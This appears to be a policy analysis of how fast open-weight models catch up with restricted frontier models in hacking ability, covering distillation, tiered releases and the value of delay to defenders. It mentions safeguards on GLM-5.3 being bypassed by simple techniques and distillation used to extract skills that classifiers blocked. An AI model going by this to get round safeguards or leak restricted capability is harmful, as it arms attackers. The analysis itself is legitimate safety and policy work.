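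The choice of test explains part of the disagreement. On AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. In longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI gives the longer attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. It may also slightly understate what the open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

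Developers can also train towards a public test, which makes their models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on those with private questions. A single release can change the measured gap too. By yaroslavvb's count, DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind in December 2024. The 17-benchmark comparison found its smallest gap a month later, when DeepSeek released R1.

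AISI's estimate of the gap was six to ten months in 2025 and has since narrowed, but models now improve more in a month. Epoch AI puts the average gap at four months, which it equates with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Past gaps also cover only levels of skill that open-weight models have already reached. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether they will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

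### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the Mythos models

The US government says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) compared K3 with leading US models whose safeguards were off. It therefore measured K3 against the skills that restricted tiers protect, which a copier can't freely query.

The researchers used two tests. ExploitBench is the browser-exploit benchmark on which Mythos 5 reached 10.75 of 16 flags. The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In the table, the US models' average score on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2's result for running arbitrary code come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

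| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to run arbitrary code, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. By May, a later version of Mythos Preview had completed it in six of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). That version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. K3's one success shows that it can take over a small, badly defended network once someone gives it a way in. The simulation has no human defenders, and the attacker isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

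K3 would have done much better on ExploitBench if it had picked up all of Fable's exploit skills. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general subjects, programming and agent tasks, because Anthropic's classifiers blocked the advanced hacking requests. If so, K3 would resemble Claude on ordinary tests but fall behind on exploits. K3's score of 32% is also close to the 35% of flags that Opus 4.8 earned in Anthropic's own run. Opus 4.8 is the model that answers Fable's blocked requests.

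This explanation is plausible, but K3 would look much the same if Moonshot had never used Fable and had simply put little work into exploits. GLM-5.2 had the same weakness.

GLM-5.3 shows how quickly a developer can correct it. Zhipu announced the model on 14 August, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had let it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. In Zhipu's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws, and beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed only those two on ExploitBench.

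*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's analysis of the model (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), concludes that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests.

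Others have confirmed that the skill is real. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular had the model attempt 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model, though it still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

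Mythos Preview's exploit skill stayed contained for about five months, from Anthropic's announcement of the model in April until Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu first gave the model to vetted security partners for two weeks. Epoch AI estimates a longer lag of six to seven months for overall cyber ability, which puts GLM-5.3 in August level with closed models from January or February. The two figures are consistent because GLM-5.3 was closer to the frontier in exploits than in cyber work as a whole.

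The restricted tier still had a purpose in August because Anthropic had already moved on to Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in about 12% of its attempts, while the leading US models in the K3 evaluation produced one for almost half of the flaws. The two sets of tests may have had different time limits and tools, but the gap is large. In practice, each level of skill becomes available outside the restricted tier after some months, while a higher level stays restricted.

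There is much less evidence on biology. The joint evaluation of K3 covered only cyber, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than American models do, but this measures its refusals rather than its biology capability. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a safety organisation, judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biology tasks. If that is right, containment may last no longer for biology than for hacking, but one evaluation of one model is weak evidence.

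### Why a short gap does not prove copying

Similar scores are weak evidence that one model was distilled from another, because companies that start later can read the same published research, train on the same public code, and aim for a result they already know is possible. Still, people tend to suspect distillation when an open-weight model catches up quickly. Two security companies found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading US models, and researchers at one of them, Graphistry, suggested that it might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

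American developers also catch up with each other quickly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics have pointed out that GPT-5.5, also released in April, equals Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. In exploit writing, Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 and about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, according to a summary of Epoch's analysis on jc-aiwiki. On that trend, another developer would have reached the same level around November, but Zhipu's GLM-5.3 reached it in August. Copied answers may have helped Zhipu, or the earlier trend may have underestimated the pace of progress.

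To separate these explanations, someone would have to train similar students with and without the teacher's data. Both students should start from the same base model and get the same computing power, practice tasks and reinforcement learning. In place of the teacher's answers, the comparison student should get the same number of answers from an open-weight model, because extra training data of any kind might help. If $m$ is the score on a hacking test, the teacher's contribution is

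$$m(\text{student with the teacher's answers})-m(\text{comparison student})$$

This gives the effect in points. To convert it to time, the researchers would keep training the comparison student until it caught up. If that took two more months, copying would have produced the skill about two months sooner, provided the developer could have started the extra training at once. If the comparison student never caught up, the teacher would have supplied something that students could not learn through practice.

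The chemistry experiments included part of this test by training students on their own answers, and those students improved little. Nobody has published a full version of the test for hacking. OpenAI's security experiment compared summaries with full reasoning traces from the same teacher.

GLM-5.3 comes closer to a natural experiment than most models. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that, according to Zhipu, the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and "every gain comes from post-training". Post-training is all the training after a model's original training on text. A larger or better base model therefore can't explain the improvement in exploits. But post-training can include both practice and distillation, and Zhipu allegedly collected another American model's solutions to hacking exercises before the release. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

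Moonshot has shown that a company can make such a comparison. It removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement-learning tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced on 24 October, while keeping general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the filtered model scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, while a similar unfiltered version scored 90.5%. The filtered model failed twice as often. Moonshot removed data by subject, so the result does not measure the effect of any particular teacher. Moonshot could run the same comparison with only Claude's answers removed, but would have little reason to publish the result.

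The same reasoning applies to a single leaked answer. When Anthropic tested weaker models on the flaws that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration. Training a student model on those answers would have given its owner nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in this result, because the incident had led the government to restrict its models. It also knew which flaws to look for, and looking for known flaws is easier than discovering them.

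Anthropic has since proposed that developers judge any bypass partly by its "capability gain", meaning how much more it lets the user do than existing tools. Developers could judge distillation leaks the same way. If a distilled copy learns only what an open-weight model can already do, the leak has not shortened containment, because the skill was already available.

### How the designs compare

A developer choosing how to build its tiers needs to know how much each design would add to what open-weight models can already do. A rough measure is

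$$\text{expected gain}=a\,r\,(S_{\text{public}}-S_{\text{open}})$$

Here $S_{\text{public}}$ is the skill of the public model with its safeguards off, and $S_{\text{open}}$ is the skill of the best open-weight student available. $r$ is the performance gap recovered, and $a$ is the chance that someone copies the model on a useful scale.

The best student on ExploitBench in July was K3, at 32%, while Mythos 5 earned 67% of the flags and Opus 4.8 earned 35%. Suppose someone is certain to copy the public tier, and their student recovers 39% of the gap, as in the chemistry experiments, which used only harmless answers. The student would gain about 14 percentage points if the public tier shares weights with Mythos 5, but about one point if the public can reach only Opus 4.8. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured $r$ for hacking and the two sets of scores come from different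 evaluators.

Shared weights with filters therefore carry the most risk, although they give customers almost all of the stronger model's general ability. Filters can lower $r$ by keeping the most useful answers out of the training data, and K3's poor results on exploits suggest that Fable's filters may have done this.

A separately trained, weaker public model leaks less because there is less to copy. But the public must do without the stronger model for as long as the developer restricts it, even for work unrelated to hacking or weapons.

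Filtering the public model's training data could preserve more of its general ability. In biology, the filtered models described earlier scored near chance on questions about dangerous knowledge, so anyone distilling them would learn little of that knowledge. Hacking skill is harder to remove. Even after filtering, K3.1 Pro outperformed its predecessor on Moonshot's cyber test, probably because getting better at general coding also made it somewhat better at hacking.

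If a model has no public release, a copier would have to steal it or get access through a vetted partner, so $a$ would be close to zero. Mythos Preview came close to this, and Anthropic reported no distillation attempts against it. Withholding release is the safest choice for a skill that could cause a catastrophe and that nobody else is about to develop. When several companies will soon have the skill, it is a poor choice, because the public loses the model's legitimate uses for only a few months' delay.

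A developer's design choices don't stop a competitor from developing the same skill. Zhipu matched Mythos Preview on exploits even though Mythos Preview was never open to the public. Whether competitors release a skill they develop independently also depends on what companies and governments allow. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". In October, China proposed a ban on exporting technology for generating malware with AI. If other developers of open-weight models showed the restraint Moonshot describes, containment would last longer, and preventing copying would matter more.

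### Do defenders benefit from the delay?

Anthropic makes the strongest case for tiers with its own results. Fasano and colleagues write that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. AISI likewise calls the gap between closed and open-weight models "preparation time". On this view, containment doesn't have to be permanent, because a flaw repaired in May can't help someone who downloads GLM-5.3 in September and attacks an updated system.

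The number of vulnerabilities found probably overstates the benefit. Finding a flaw protects nobody until the developer repairs it and users install the update. Some of the discoveries may also have come from higher spending, which, according to the jc-aiwiki summary, surged as reported flaws rose. It is therefore unclear how much the model itself added. A fair test would compare equally funded teams, some using this model and others an older one, by how many serious flaws they got repaired.

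A head start also helps less with flaws that defenders have only just fixed. An October report listed by Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits after Mozilla published the fixes but before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Browser developers can respond by publishing and shipping fixes at the same time, but a hospital that updates its equipment once a year would gain little from a five-month delay.

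Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that progress in open-weight models has overtaken the debate about restricting Mythos. The newsletter agrees with a warning from the Five Eyes, the cyber agencies of five English-speaking countries, that AI is speeding up attacks and that organisations need to prepare. That is good advice, but the delay is still useful. If open-weight models will have the skill in five months, a company that uses those months to fix its software is better off than one that gets no warning.

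By 6 October, more than a month after Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does count against predictions of immediate harm, but victims can take months to discover an intrusion and may never learn which model the attacker used. The lack of attributed attacks could also mean that defenders used their head start well.

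### Is the importance of distillation overstated?

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of Chinese companies' AI development and say it makes that development much faster and cheaper. They also argue that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the value of the data DeepSeek took from American models. The strongest support for their position is the evidence that worked reasoning transfers well and the scale of the alleged campaigns, since companies would be unlikely to pay for millions of requests if the answers were useless.

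But the agencies offer no comparison showing that distillation is the core. A company still needs chips to train a large base model, engineers who can make the training work, and its own research. OpenAI and Anthropic reached similar results on many cyber benchmarks in the same month, which suggests independent research can close a gap quickly. Zhipu attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains to post-training, and practice on checkable hacking tasks could account for many of them.

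Mowshowitz takes a position between the two. His best guess in July was that K3 was six months behind the frontier, with its post-training closer and its pretraining further back. He also thought it was "somewhat distilled". Copied answers could explain this pattern if they helped with post-training while a shortage of chips held back pretraining. But a company that was short of chips and good at reinforcement learning could produce the same pattern without copying, so the pattern alone can't show whether distillation helped.

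Some supporters of open models see a commercial motive in the warnings. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes a dispute between Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours caution. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with cheap open-weight ones. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6, and honest customers can make the same saving. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, because companies that run their own models buy chips. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute makes an argument that doesn't depend on either company's interests, which is that open models keep a few companies from controlling the technology.

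Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, which is a reason to check its claims. CAISI, Japan's AI Safety Institute and Irregular all found that GLM-5.3 has advanced hacking skills, as Anthropic claimed. None of their reported results shows that these skills came from distillation. Anthropic could test that link by training an open-weight model with and without the answers Fable is permitted to give, and letting AISI or CAISI measure the difference.
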